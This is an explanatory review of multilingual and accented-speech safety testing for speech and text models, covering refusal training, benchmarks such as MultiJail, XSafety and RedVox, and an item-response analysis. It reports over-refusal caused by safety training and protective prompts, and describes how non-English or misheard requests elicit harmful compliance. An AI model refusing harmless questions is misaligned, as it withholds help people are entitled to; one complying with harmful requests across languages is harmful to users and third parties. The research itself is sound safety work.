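# Safety training beyond written English: gaps in multilingual and accented speech

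## How speech models work and where safety training enters

Safety training is the stage of building a language model when developers teach it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A speech model is a language model that accepts spoken input and answers in text or speech. Most safety training and testing uses written English, as Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) note in *SpeechJBB*, a study of harmful requests spoken in five European languages. But people talk to speech models in many languages and accents. If a model refuses a harmful request typed in English but helpfully answers the same request spoken in Italian, there is a safety gap between the two. Researchers disagree about how large such gaps are and what causes them.

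### How a text model comes to refuse

Developers first pre-train a text model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it doesn't yet answer questions consistently, let alone refuse harmful requests.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Developers pair requests with good replies and train the model to reproduce those replies. Some requests are harmful, and the good reply to those is a refusal. Preference training follows, in which developers give the model two ranked answers to the same request and train it towards the better one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, describes one way to make such pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, with some randomness. If the three answers include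 both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen answer in the pair and the unsafe one becomes the rejected answer.

Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, offers a rare chance to see how each training stage affects safety, because the institute released the versions saved after each stage. The final stage, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model after every stage on two standard sets of harmful requests. A judge model, a language model that labels other models' answers, marked each answer safe or unsafe.

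| Olmo 3 7B after | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| pre-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the fall happened when the model was trained on example answers. Preference training then reversed a little of it on both sets, so not every stage of training makes the model safer. These results cover only one model family, and the pre-training figure is not quite comparable with the others because Latif and colleagues had to prompt that version with raw text and the later ones in chat format. SORRY-Bench's own scoring model gives higher figures throughout (55.4%, 14.2%, 24.9% and 24.1%), but the pattern is the same.

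*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports that the training material contains 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 ranked pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety collections in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. The rest is largely ordinary chat, mathematics and instruction-following.

### Two ways to add speech

The older design is the cascaded system, in which one program transcribes the speech, a text model answers the transcript, and a further program may read the answer aloud. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main advantage of this design as the benefit it gets from all the safety work already done on text. However, transcription errors accumulate, and tone, emotion and accent are lost before the text model receives anything. An accent can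 therefore change the answer only by causing a transcription error.

An end-to-end speech model does without the transcript. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, divide it into parts that work in sequence. A sound encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connecting layer, the projector, converts these into the form in which the language model represents words, and often shortens the series as well. The language model then produces its answer one token at a time:

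next token = language model(projector(encoder(sound)), typed text and answer so far)

A three-second question recorded at 16,000 samples a second becomes 48,000 numbers. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the Korean company Naver, reduces sound to 25 vectors a second, or about 75 for the question. Alibaba's newer encoder, in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), produces 6.25 vectors a second, or fewer than 20 for the same question. The language model can then process the question much as it would a short typed sentence.

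Of these parts, only the language model usually arrives with safety training. The encoder comes from work on sound. Naver started with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and Alibaba trained its own encoder on 40 million hours of labelled audio. None of that work involves teaching a model to refuse requests. The projector is usually trained from scratch and is often very simple. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Kimi-Audio among the models that use a plain linear layer. According to Arora and colleagues, many speech models start from a text model that has already been trained on example answers and preferences. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) describes the whole class of models as a speech front end attached to a safety-trained text model. One popular recipe, which *Measuring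 the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) sets out, trains only the projector and leaves the language model unchanged.

Not every speech model inherits refusals from a text model. Moshi, an open dialogue model, starts from a text model that had only pre-training, so any tendency to refuse must come from what its developers did afterwards. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that Qwen3-Omni takes its language model from Qwen3 and keeps it fixed while the projectors and then the encoders are trained. But Alibaba released Qwen3 both with and without the later stages of training, and only the version with them would carry over refusals. The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini have not published their designs, according to the survey by Arora and colleagues.

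A speech model built on a safety-trained text model can still comply with harmful requests. Foo and Lee put harmful requests to six open speech models in a single synthetic voice. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them, DeSTA2.5 87%, Ultravox 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 68% and Voxtral 60%, while LLaMA-Omni refused almost none. One reason may be the training done after the speech and text components are joined. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on harmless audio weakened refusals in models of three different designs. Another reason may be that the speech training data contains too few harmful requests. A common way to align speech with text is to feed a transcript to the text model, record its answer, and train the speech model to give the same answer to the recording. This would teach the speech model to refuse if the recordings included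 harmful requests, but they often come from speech recognition datasets, which presumably contain very few.

The two designs also overlap. DeSTA2.5 feeds its language model both the encoded sound and a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language model and found that Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. So a model called "end-to-end" may still make no use of how a person sounds.

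### Language, dialect, accent and code-switching

Language, dialect, accent and code-switching are easy to confuse, and a study designed to vary one can end up varying another. English and Italian are different languages. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. In African American English, for example, "she be taking two" means that she regularly takes two, which a reader who knows only standard English may miss. An accent involves only pronunciation and reflects a speaker's region, community or first language. Many Italians speaking English, for example, pronounce "pill" much like "peel". Many bilingual people code-switch, which means mixing two languages within one utterance, as in "Can I take *un'altra pastiglia*?" (another tablet).

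Writing preserves code-switching and a dialect's words and grammar, but not accent. Typed tests can therefore reveal a good deal about how a model handles different languages and something about how it handles dialects, but testing the effects of accent requires audio.

### One request by three routes

Suppose someone in pain asks, "Can I take more paracetamol than the leaflet says?" Too much paracetamol damages the liver, so a safe answer discourages taking more and suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor, even though the question sounds harmless and most people who ask it mean no harm.

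*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a speech model can fail to respond to a cue in the sound itself, such as a child's voice asking how to change a light bulb. The model can miss the cue, misinterpret it, or recognise it and fail to act on it. The same division applies to the words of a harmful request, which the model can mishear, hear correctly but misunderstand, or understand and still not refuse.

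When someone types the question in English, the model cannot mishear it, and the wording resembles the sentences on which the model learned to refuse. The model may still fail to refuse, but safety training prepared it best for typed English.

When the question is spoken in accented English, the speech recogniser may get it wrong. Suppose someone asks about taking more paracetamol than the leaflet allows, and the transcript reads "Can I take paracetamol as the leaflet says?" Two errors in nine words have turned a risky request into a sensible one, so the model tells the speaker that it is fine. Ceccatelli and colleagues warn more generally that accent and pronunciation can distort the words that matter for safety before any safeguard processes them. In a cascade, an engineer can find the error by reading the transcript, but an end-to-end model doesn't leave one.

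In Italian the same person might say, "*Posso prendere più Tachipirina di quanto c'è scritto sul foglietto?*" Many Italians know paracetamol by the brand name Tachipirina. The model can recognize every word correctly and still miss the meaning if its training didn't firmly link Tachipirina to paracetamol and paracetamol to liver damage.

The model may also get all of that right and still fail to refuse. It could translate the sentence perfectly, and would say the plan is dangerous if asked. Yet it answers the original question with a larger dose, because it learned to refuse mostly English text and this request does not trigger those refusals. There is evidence for this failure, though it is harder to believe than a mishearing. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that some of the models best at recognising and understanding speech were among the easiest to lead into harmful answers. *Benign Fine-Tuning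 Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* found that retrained models still detected harmful content internally after they had stopped refusing it.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one failure can leave the others in place or even expose them. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful requests in African languages, found that poor comprehension was the main bottleneck. With English mixed into the prompts, the models went off topic less often. Harmful answers became more common for some combinations of model and language, but stayed level or fell for others. Models that understood a request better were able to refuse it, but whether they did depended on their safety training.

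### Four outcomes

Comparing studies requires common labels for the models' answers. In a refusal, the model recognises a request as harmful and declines it. An answer is safe by accident when it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request, as when a question about exceeding a dose gets a reply about where to find the leaflet. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) use that label in *RedVox*, a collection of harmful requests that volunteers recorded in five languages, and do not treat such answers as strong evidence of safety. That seems right, since the protection disappears once the model's comprehension improves. Ceccatelli and colleagues have a similar category, deflection, for off-topic answers that neither refuse nor help. They also count an empty reply as a refusal, which is generous, because a model might also return nothing when it fails to process the sound.

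Harmful compliance means that the model partly or wholly fulfils a harmful request. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that end this way, and papers usually call it the jailbreak or attack success rate. Savoldi and colleagues place a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for instance for answers whose harmfulness depends on local law. Ceccatelli and colleagues have no such middle label, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Some answers are also hard for people to classify. When two annotators labelled 180 answers for *SpeechJBB*, they disagreed on 24. In 21 of those cases they disagreed about whether the answer was a deflection or harmful compliance, and in none did one annotator choose harmful compliance and the other refusal.

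Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request such as "What is the maximum dose on the leaflet?" Safety training itself can cause it. *How I Aligned Your Model* mixes general instructions into its training data because the safety data alone pair short requests almost entirely with refusals, which could easily teach a model to refuse anything short. Defences added later can also cause over-refusal. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SARSteer* that protective instructions in the prompt led speech models to refuse harmless spoken questions. A harmful compliance rate does not measure this error, so a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero.

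## Why safety data are mostly in written English

The evidence that safety training happens mostly in written English is patchy. Much of it concerns the languages developers use to test their models, which may differ from the languages they use to train them.

### What developers have disclosed

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that learned from feedback given by about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the contractors were mostly English speakers and that the data consisted almost entirely of English instructions.

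That was four years ago, but the industry still describes its training in much the same way. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This is best read as informed testimony. The forum is an association of leading AI developers, whose members should know how their own models are trained, but it gives no figures for training, and the studies it cites at that point count the languages in safety tests.

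*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leading models that had a system report, a document in which the developer describes a model and how it was built and tested. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five reports described both safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers) in several languages.

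None of these sources reports each language's share of the safety data for a current speech model, the figure that would settle the question.

### What speech model releases report

For speech models, the best evidence is a survey that Savoldi and colleagues published in June 2026 alongside their RedVox recordings. They read the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 speech models that can follow open-ended instructions, and searched them for words such as "safety", "toxicity", "jailbreak" and "red teaming". Eleven of the 38 documented a safety evaluation and named its languages. Eight of those were evaluated only in English, and the other three, about 8% of all 38 models, were evaluated in at least one other language.

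| Model | Languages of the safety evaluation | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese, Chinese | text, speech, images |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | English, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | text, speech |
| Raon Speech | English, Korean | speech |

Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal has the broadest coverage, but the company has not released the test data, so outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation or judge how natural the Italian or Japanese requests were.

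None of the four proprietary models in the survey is among the 11. Google's Gemini 3, Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic and Google's open model Gemma 4 come with some account of safety testing, but Savoldi and colleagues found no mention of the languages tested. They list only text and images as tested inputs for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, though both models also accept speech.

The 8% figure is based on three models, so two more multilingual evaluations would raise it to 13%. It also reflects only one point in time. The survey was meant to take the latest model in each family, but it lists Qwen3-Omni even though the paper's references include the report on its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni. A keyword search could also miss a safety evaluation that a developer published separately or described in different terms.

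A missing report of testing does not prove missing training, since a company could train its model to refuse in twenty languages and publish nothing about it. Documentation can also be a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. For Qwen3-Omni, the survey found only an English evaluation and no report of safety training, filtering or guardrails, yet in the RedVox tests it gave unsafe answers only slightly more often than the proprietary models. It may have inherited its refusals from the text model inside it. Phi-4-Multimodal did much worse in the same tests despite its fuller documentation. SeaLLMs-Audio has reported tests in four languages but no reported safety training.

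The survey therefore provides little evidence about how safe any particular model is, but it shows how limited the public information is. Someone choosing a speech model for an Italian advice line would find a published safety evaluation in Italian for only one of the 38 models surveyed.

### What reviews of the research have found

Academic research also favors English, and the evidence for this is better. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. Researchers had studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. Chinese has an enormous amount of text and a large research community, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

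This count may overstate the imbalance somewhat. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier review selected papers whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". A study of insults in Ukrainian or hate speech in Hindi might use neither word. Toxicity is the most common subject in the non-English work that Krasnodębska and colleagues collected, so this filter could well have missed more non-English papers than English ones.

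*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving model safety, identified the lack of non-English data as the most apparent gap. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, 78.5% of the datasets it lists are only in English.

They then examined 43 studies that went beyond English. The datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared in one each. On a scale that sorts languages into six classes by digital resources, 89.7% of the datasets included a language from the richest class and 7.7% included one from the poorest. "Multilingual" in this literature often means English plus a few other large languages.

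Of the 42 studies in the same review that ran experiments, 36 only tested existing models. The other six trained a model further, and five of those also ran tests. Published work outside English therefore contains few tests and far less material for teaching models to refuse.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages of other regions. They say models behave less safely in low-resource languages partly because there is too little preference data from native speakers. Their other reasons include uneven pre-training and the poor transfer of what a model learned about safety in English. These other reasons concern what happens inside a trained model and don't explain why developers collected mostly English safety data.

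All four reviews find an imbalance towards English, though they are not fully independent, since Krasnodębska and colleagues drew some of their papers from the references of *SafetyPrompts*. The reviews may also miss the same kinds of datasets. Krasnodębska and colleagues searched with English keywords and think it highly probable that they missed useful datasets, especially for low-resource languages. For example, a Korean safety dataset described only in Korean would be easy to overlook. The true imbalance could therefore be smaller than the published figures suggest, but reversing a ratio of almost ten to one would take a great many overlooked datasets.

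Some safety testing is starting to cover more languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the AILuminate test set now covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. In February 2026, developers also signed commitments in New Delhi that recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks still cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

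### Policies and the people who apply them

Before developers can write safety examples, they need a policy that sets out what the model should refuse, answer with care or simply answer. If a company writes the policy in English, with American or European law in mind, its first examples will probably also be in English and will probably concern harms familiar to the people who wrote the policy. This is an inference, because company policies and the discussions behind them are mostly private.

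There is better evidence that such a policy would miss some harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. Someone writing a policy in California might never have heard of the products. Singapore's media and technology authority ran an exercise in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same answer can carry different risks in different places. For example, information about a biological material may pose much more risk where access to the material is unrestricted than where the law restricts it.

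Translating a policy would not be enough, because someone has to know which local harms to add. Tests, at least, can account for these harms. ML-Bench, which Lemofouet and colleagues mention, covers 14 languages and takes its rules from regional regulations.

The best-documented cause, at least for InstructGPT, is the supply of annotators, the people who write and rank answers. OpenAI chose its contractors partly on how well they recognised sensitive prompts and partly on how often their labels agreed with its researchers' labels. Researchers can check agreement only in languages they read, so the selection process probably favoured English, whatever languages the available contractors spoke.

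Qualified reviewers are even harder to find for dangerous technical subjects. Someone who judges a Telugu answer about a pathogen needs to be a native speaker and understand biology, and the Frontier Model Forum stresses that fluency alone is not enough. Test questions about weapons may also contain dangerous details, which could leak through each additional translator, translation service or annotation platform. Export controls can further restrict who may read the questions.

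These are good reasons for the shortage of multilingual data on biological weapons. They apply much less to Italian data on drugs, self-harm or buying an unregistered gun, because reviewers of that data need no security clearance and far less specialist knowledge.

### Why English benchmarks lead to more English

Once a good English benchmark exists, the cheapest way to get a Spanish one is to translate it. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite eight studies that relied solely on automatic translation. Translation also lets researchers test a model with the same requests in every language, which a fair comparison requires.

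Even researchers who want natural requests tend to start from existing ones. Savoldi and colleagues took theirs from M-ALERT, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and SHADES, a collection of stereotypes. They did so partly to spare participants the work of inventing harmful content. The non-English requests in M-ALERT were machine translations, which participants had to check and correct.

A translated benchmark keeps the selection of harms made for the English original. Lemofouet and colleagues also note that translation often fails to preserve harmful or toxic intent. One project they review had to devise a method to keep toxic language toxic when translating text in Singlish, Singapore's everyday mixture of English with other local languages. A threat that is translated as a mild complaint is no longer a good example of something to refuse.

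The evidence above shows how published tests are usually built. Developers may well have built their private training data the same way, but that is a guess.

English tools can also be the sensible choice in the short run. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research finding that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and then classifying it detected toxicity better than multilingual classifiers did. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably choose to improve the English classifier next. If developers keep making that choice, tools for other languages don't improve.

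### Judge models and the cost of native speakers

Judge models don't appear to be equally reliable in every language, which limits how far automatic labelling can replace native speakers in producing and checking safety data. In joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the judge models' labels differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

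Savoldi and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, their judge model, with human labels on 250 answers, 50 in each of five languages. They scored it with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. When sorting answers into safe, controversial and unsafe, the judge scored 0.89 in English and between 0.73 and 0.79 in the other four languages. But when identifying refusals, it scored lowest in English, at 0.80, compared with 0.92 in Spanish and French. Judges may work best in English on some tasks but not others, though with 50 answers per language, a few labels can shift a score noticeably.

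Evaluating speech also depends on text. Savoldi and colleagues transcribed the recordings before giving them to the judge model, because judge models that take audio as input currently perform worse.

According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, 26 of 42 studies used only automatic evaluation, 12 combined it with human judgement and four relied on people alone. They say purely human evaluation is rare, likely because it is expensive and complicated in many languages, but they give no prices.

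The workload in the RedVox study makes their suggestion plausible. GPT-5.5 labelled more than 62,000 answers. To check just 250 of those labels, Savoldi and colleagues needed two native speakers for each language and a third person to settle disagreements. Labelling answers in a sixth language would have taken little more than another batch of requests to GPT-5.5, but checking them would have meant finding more native speakers who understood the labels and were willing to read harmful material.

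### The difficulty of recording harmful speech

Written safety data in a new language are expensive, but a small team can type them. Spoken data require voices, and researchers often use synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues explain that many items in VoxSafeBench began as text because suitable speech datasets are scarce. They removed prompts that were too long, ambiguous or unnatural to say aloud, generated English and Chinese speech from the rest, and discarded any recording with a word error rate above 5%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

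The last step is a sensible quality check, since garbled recordings are of very little use for testing, but it also removes the speech that a model is most likely to mishear. The resulting speech data stay close to the written sentences they were made from.

To collect spoken prompts in five languages for RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 researchers from seven European institutions, all unpaid volunteers. Eighteen recorded in English, and eight to ten recorded in each of German, Italian, French and Spanish. Because so few volunteers recorded in these four languages, the team used only half as many source prompts for each as for English.

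They then asked separately for permission to release the recordings, and only half of the participants agreed. The collection shrank from 6,118 entries to 3,414, and from 52 voices to 26. The public dataset kept 781 of 971 Italian entries but only 354 of 1,036 Spanish entries, which came from three speakers. Although the project set out to look beyond English, English ended up as the largest part of the public dataset, at 40%.

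A questionnaire helps explain the refusals. Participants rated their comfort with creating and releasing different kinds of material on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for text was 4 or above, even for releasing harmful content. The average for voice was much lower, and 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable or very uncomfortable releasing recordings of harmful content. The paper does not state how many people answered, but the reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 39, and several could not come from all 52 participants, so about a quarter probably did not respond.

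People seem to feel more personally responsible for a harmful request when they say it aloud than when they write it. When asked, 56.4% of respondents said this was true of them, and another 23.1% said it probably was. Many also feared that someone might recognise their voice and associate them with the content (43.6% yes, 17.9% probably). Some had trouble finding a private place to say such things aloud.

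These volunteers worked on speech and AI safety and recognised the value of the research. Members of the public might be even more reluctant, and paid voice actors less so. A company could also pay its speakers and promise never to publish the recordings. The questionnaire therefore documents an obstacle to public test data in real voices, but it is much less certain that the same obstacle explains a shortage of recorded speech in companies' private safety training.

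Of the respondents, 48.7% wanted technology to anonymise their voices and 28.2% wanted strong privacy guarantees. Disguising voices might persuade more people to take part. But if the software also removed their accents, the recordings would be of little use for testing whether accents affect a model's refusals.

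## Tests with written requests in many languages

Typed requests are far easier to collect than recordings, so most of what researchers know about safety across languages comes from written tests. Researchers usually translate a set of harmful requests into several languages, give every version to the same models, and compare how often the models comply. Because the requests are the same in every language, differences in subject matter can't explain a higher rate of compliance in Swahili than in English.

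A higher rate of harmful answers in Swahili can have causes other than weaker safety training, such as a bad translation or a judge model that is inaccurate in Swahili. A lower rate can also mislead if many of the Swahili answers are safe only by accident.

### Early results from XSafety and MultiJail

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a set of 2,800 requests in each of ten languages. It covers 14 kinds of safety problem, 13 of them taken from a Chinese dataset. The team ran the requests through Google Translate and paid professional translators to proofread the results twice. The proofreaders changed 15.5% of the material in the first round and 3.4% in the second, which suggests how many errors automatic translation alone can leave.

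All four models tested were safest in English. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English requests and to 15.9% on average in the other nine languages, including 37.4% in Bengali. Across the four models, the average rate of unsafe answers was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages. ChatGPT also judged whether the answers were safe, using English translations, and human annotators agreed with 88.5% of its labels. Some of the smaller gaps are therefore uncertain, but the gap in Bengali is probably too large to be due to labelling errors.

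MultiJail, another early test, consists of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that MultiJail's creators found low-resource languages about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content from a model. For some years the standard view was that models are less safe in other languages than in English, and least safe in those with the least training text.

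### A formula for separating the causes

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used MultiJail again in a much larger experiment. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok (xAI) and DeepSeek families. Most were the smaller and cheaper models in their families. The team ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

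GPT-5.2 judged the answers. It counted an answer as safe if the tested model refused or gave only general information that nobody could act on. Two members of the team checked 300 of its labels and agreed with 93.2% and 96.6% of them.

A harmful compliance rate lumps every cause of failure together. To separate them, the team borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the model takes the place of the student, the request is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct:

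P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers approach 1 and large negative numbers approach 0. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | a model | how reliably it answers harmful requests safely |
| δ | a model in one language | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) that model is in the language than θ alone would suggest |
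| β | a request | how hard it is to answer safely in English |
| γ | a language | the difficulty that the language adds for every model and every request |
| τ | a request in one language | any further difficulty of that particular request in that language |
| α | a request | how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the point of comparison, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

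In an invented example, a model has θ = 1 and an easy request has β = −1 and α = 1. In English, the sum in the brackets is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. The request is then translated into a language with γ = 0.3, where it is especially hard (τ = 0.7). If δ = 0, the sum drops to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Most of that drop comes from τ, so a developer should check the request and its translation before concluding that the model is unsafe in the whole language.

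Another model might have δ = 1.5 in the same language. Its sum would be 2.5 and its probability 0.92, higher than in English, even though both the language and the request are harder than before.

If a request in English has β = 0.5 and α = 1, a model with θ = 0 answers it safely 38% of the time and a model with θ = 1 does so 62% of the time. Raising α to 3 changes these rates to 18% and 82%, so the request separates the two models much better.

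Giving each model a single θ makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harmful request also tend to refuse others. Zhang and colleagues checked this across the 18 harm categories in MultiJail and found that it was largely true.

Telling γ from τ is harder. If every request is slightly harder in Thai, the cause could be the language as a whole or a separate difficulty in each request, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. The team therefore picked the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages and held τ close to zero for them. It also assumed that τ is small for most of the others. On simulated data that resembled the real data, this method picked requests much better than chance. But when half of the simulated requests were harder outside English and none were easier, it did worse than picking at random.

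The formula was good at predicting answers that had not been used to fit it. The team measured this with AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. When the team hid a random fifth of the data, the formula scored 0.94, and the best simple method, which looks up how often models answer a given request safely in a given language, scored 0.89. When the team hid a whole model family, the lookup scored 0.86 and the formula 0.83. I would therefore trust the formula more to describe these models than to predict new ones, and I would trust the split between γ and τ less than the plain compliance rates.

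### Models that were least safe in English

The main surprise is that 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest raw rate of harmful compliance in English. These were all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. GPT models more often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The difference is large for Grok. The right-hand column leaves out requests that the provider's system blocked and answers that showed the model had not understood the language.

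| Language | Grok's harmful compliance rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Most of the gap comes from the Grok versions that answer without first reasoning step by step. They complied with 35.4% of the requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the versions that reason first.

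The evidence is much weaker without Grok. If there were no real differences between the ten languages, English would come last in about 10% of configurations by chance. It came last in 22 of 61 (36%), but in only 6 of 45 (13%) when Grok is excluded. Four of those six are a single DeepSeek model at different levels of randomness. That model complied with only about 3% of requests overall, so a few requests could decide which language came last.

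English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the configurations. But Grok accounted for more than a quarter of them and had the highest compliance rates, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Grok.

### Misunderstood and mistranslated requests

To test whether Grok only looks safer in Bengali because it understands less Bengali, the team had GPT-4.1-mini look for answers in which Grok said it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation or wrote something unrelated. These made up 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages, with the highest rate, 4%, in Javanese. After they were removed, the rate of unsafe answers was still at least six percentage points higher in English than in the other three languages.

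This rules out complete incomprehension, but the check counted any answer that engaged with the content as genuine, so a model that misread one important word and then answered a harmless question would have passed. The 300 pairs of answers that the team read are better evidence. The English answer typically complied in detail, while its counterpart in a low-resource language was a short refusal. A model that refuses has usually recognised that something is wrong with the request.

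Translation errors mattered little overall. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable faults in 11% of them, a high rate for a dataset that was supposed to come from native translators. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

A few bad translations produced some of the largest values of τ. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and a question about selling illegal drugs became one about medicine. Some answers counted as unsafe may have been reasonable replies to the translated question. Errors like these make models look less safe outside English, so they can't explain why Grok looks safer there.

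The native speakers also reviewed 30 requests with perfect translations and very high τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

### What could explain the reversal

Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know why some models do worse in English. The requests may work best in the language people wrote them in, but the team doubts this because all the models received the same requests and only some did worse in English. The team also repeated the test on part of XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English.

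The XSafety result is stronger evidence than the team suggests. They describe both datasets as written in English, but most of XSafety was originally written in Chinese, so an advantage for the original language should have made Chinese look worst. However, the set of models that reversed changed between datasets, with eight GPT configurations replacing eight Grok configurations. If a model's weakest language changes with the dataset, it is hard to call the reversal a stable property of that model. The XSafety test also used only one answer per request, so chance had more influence.

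Developers may also differ in how they balance helpfulness and safety. A company that wants a permissive assistant might train it to be permissive mostly in English, leaving it more cautious in other languages. This explanation would fit Grok, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Grok may also refuse more requests of every kind outside English. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests that would reveal this. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, and a model that refuses those is scored as safe. These requests could account for a good part of the reversal but not all of it, since they make up 14% of the set and the gap between English and Bengali in the non-reasoning Grok models is almost 17 percentage points.

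Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. Its agreement with the human checkers was lower in Bengali and Javanese than in English, but it was perfect in Swahili, where Grok was also clearly safer. The check of the judge covered only 30 answers per language.

### How much depends on the choice of models

Other recent tests include different models and mostly find the older pattern, with exceptions. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models 670 requests in each of four languages and scored their safety from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall, so the test was too easy to reveal any gap in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. The overall score includes English, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

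Two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher overall than in English, which fits the Stanford result. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both overall and in English. It is a later model than the ones Stanford tested, and the two tests used different requests and languages, so it isn't clear whether the reversal comes from a change xAI made or from the test.

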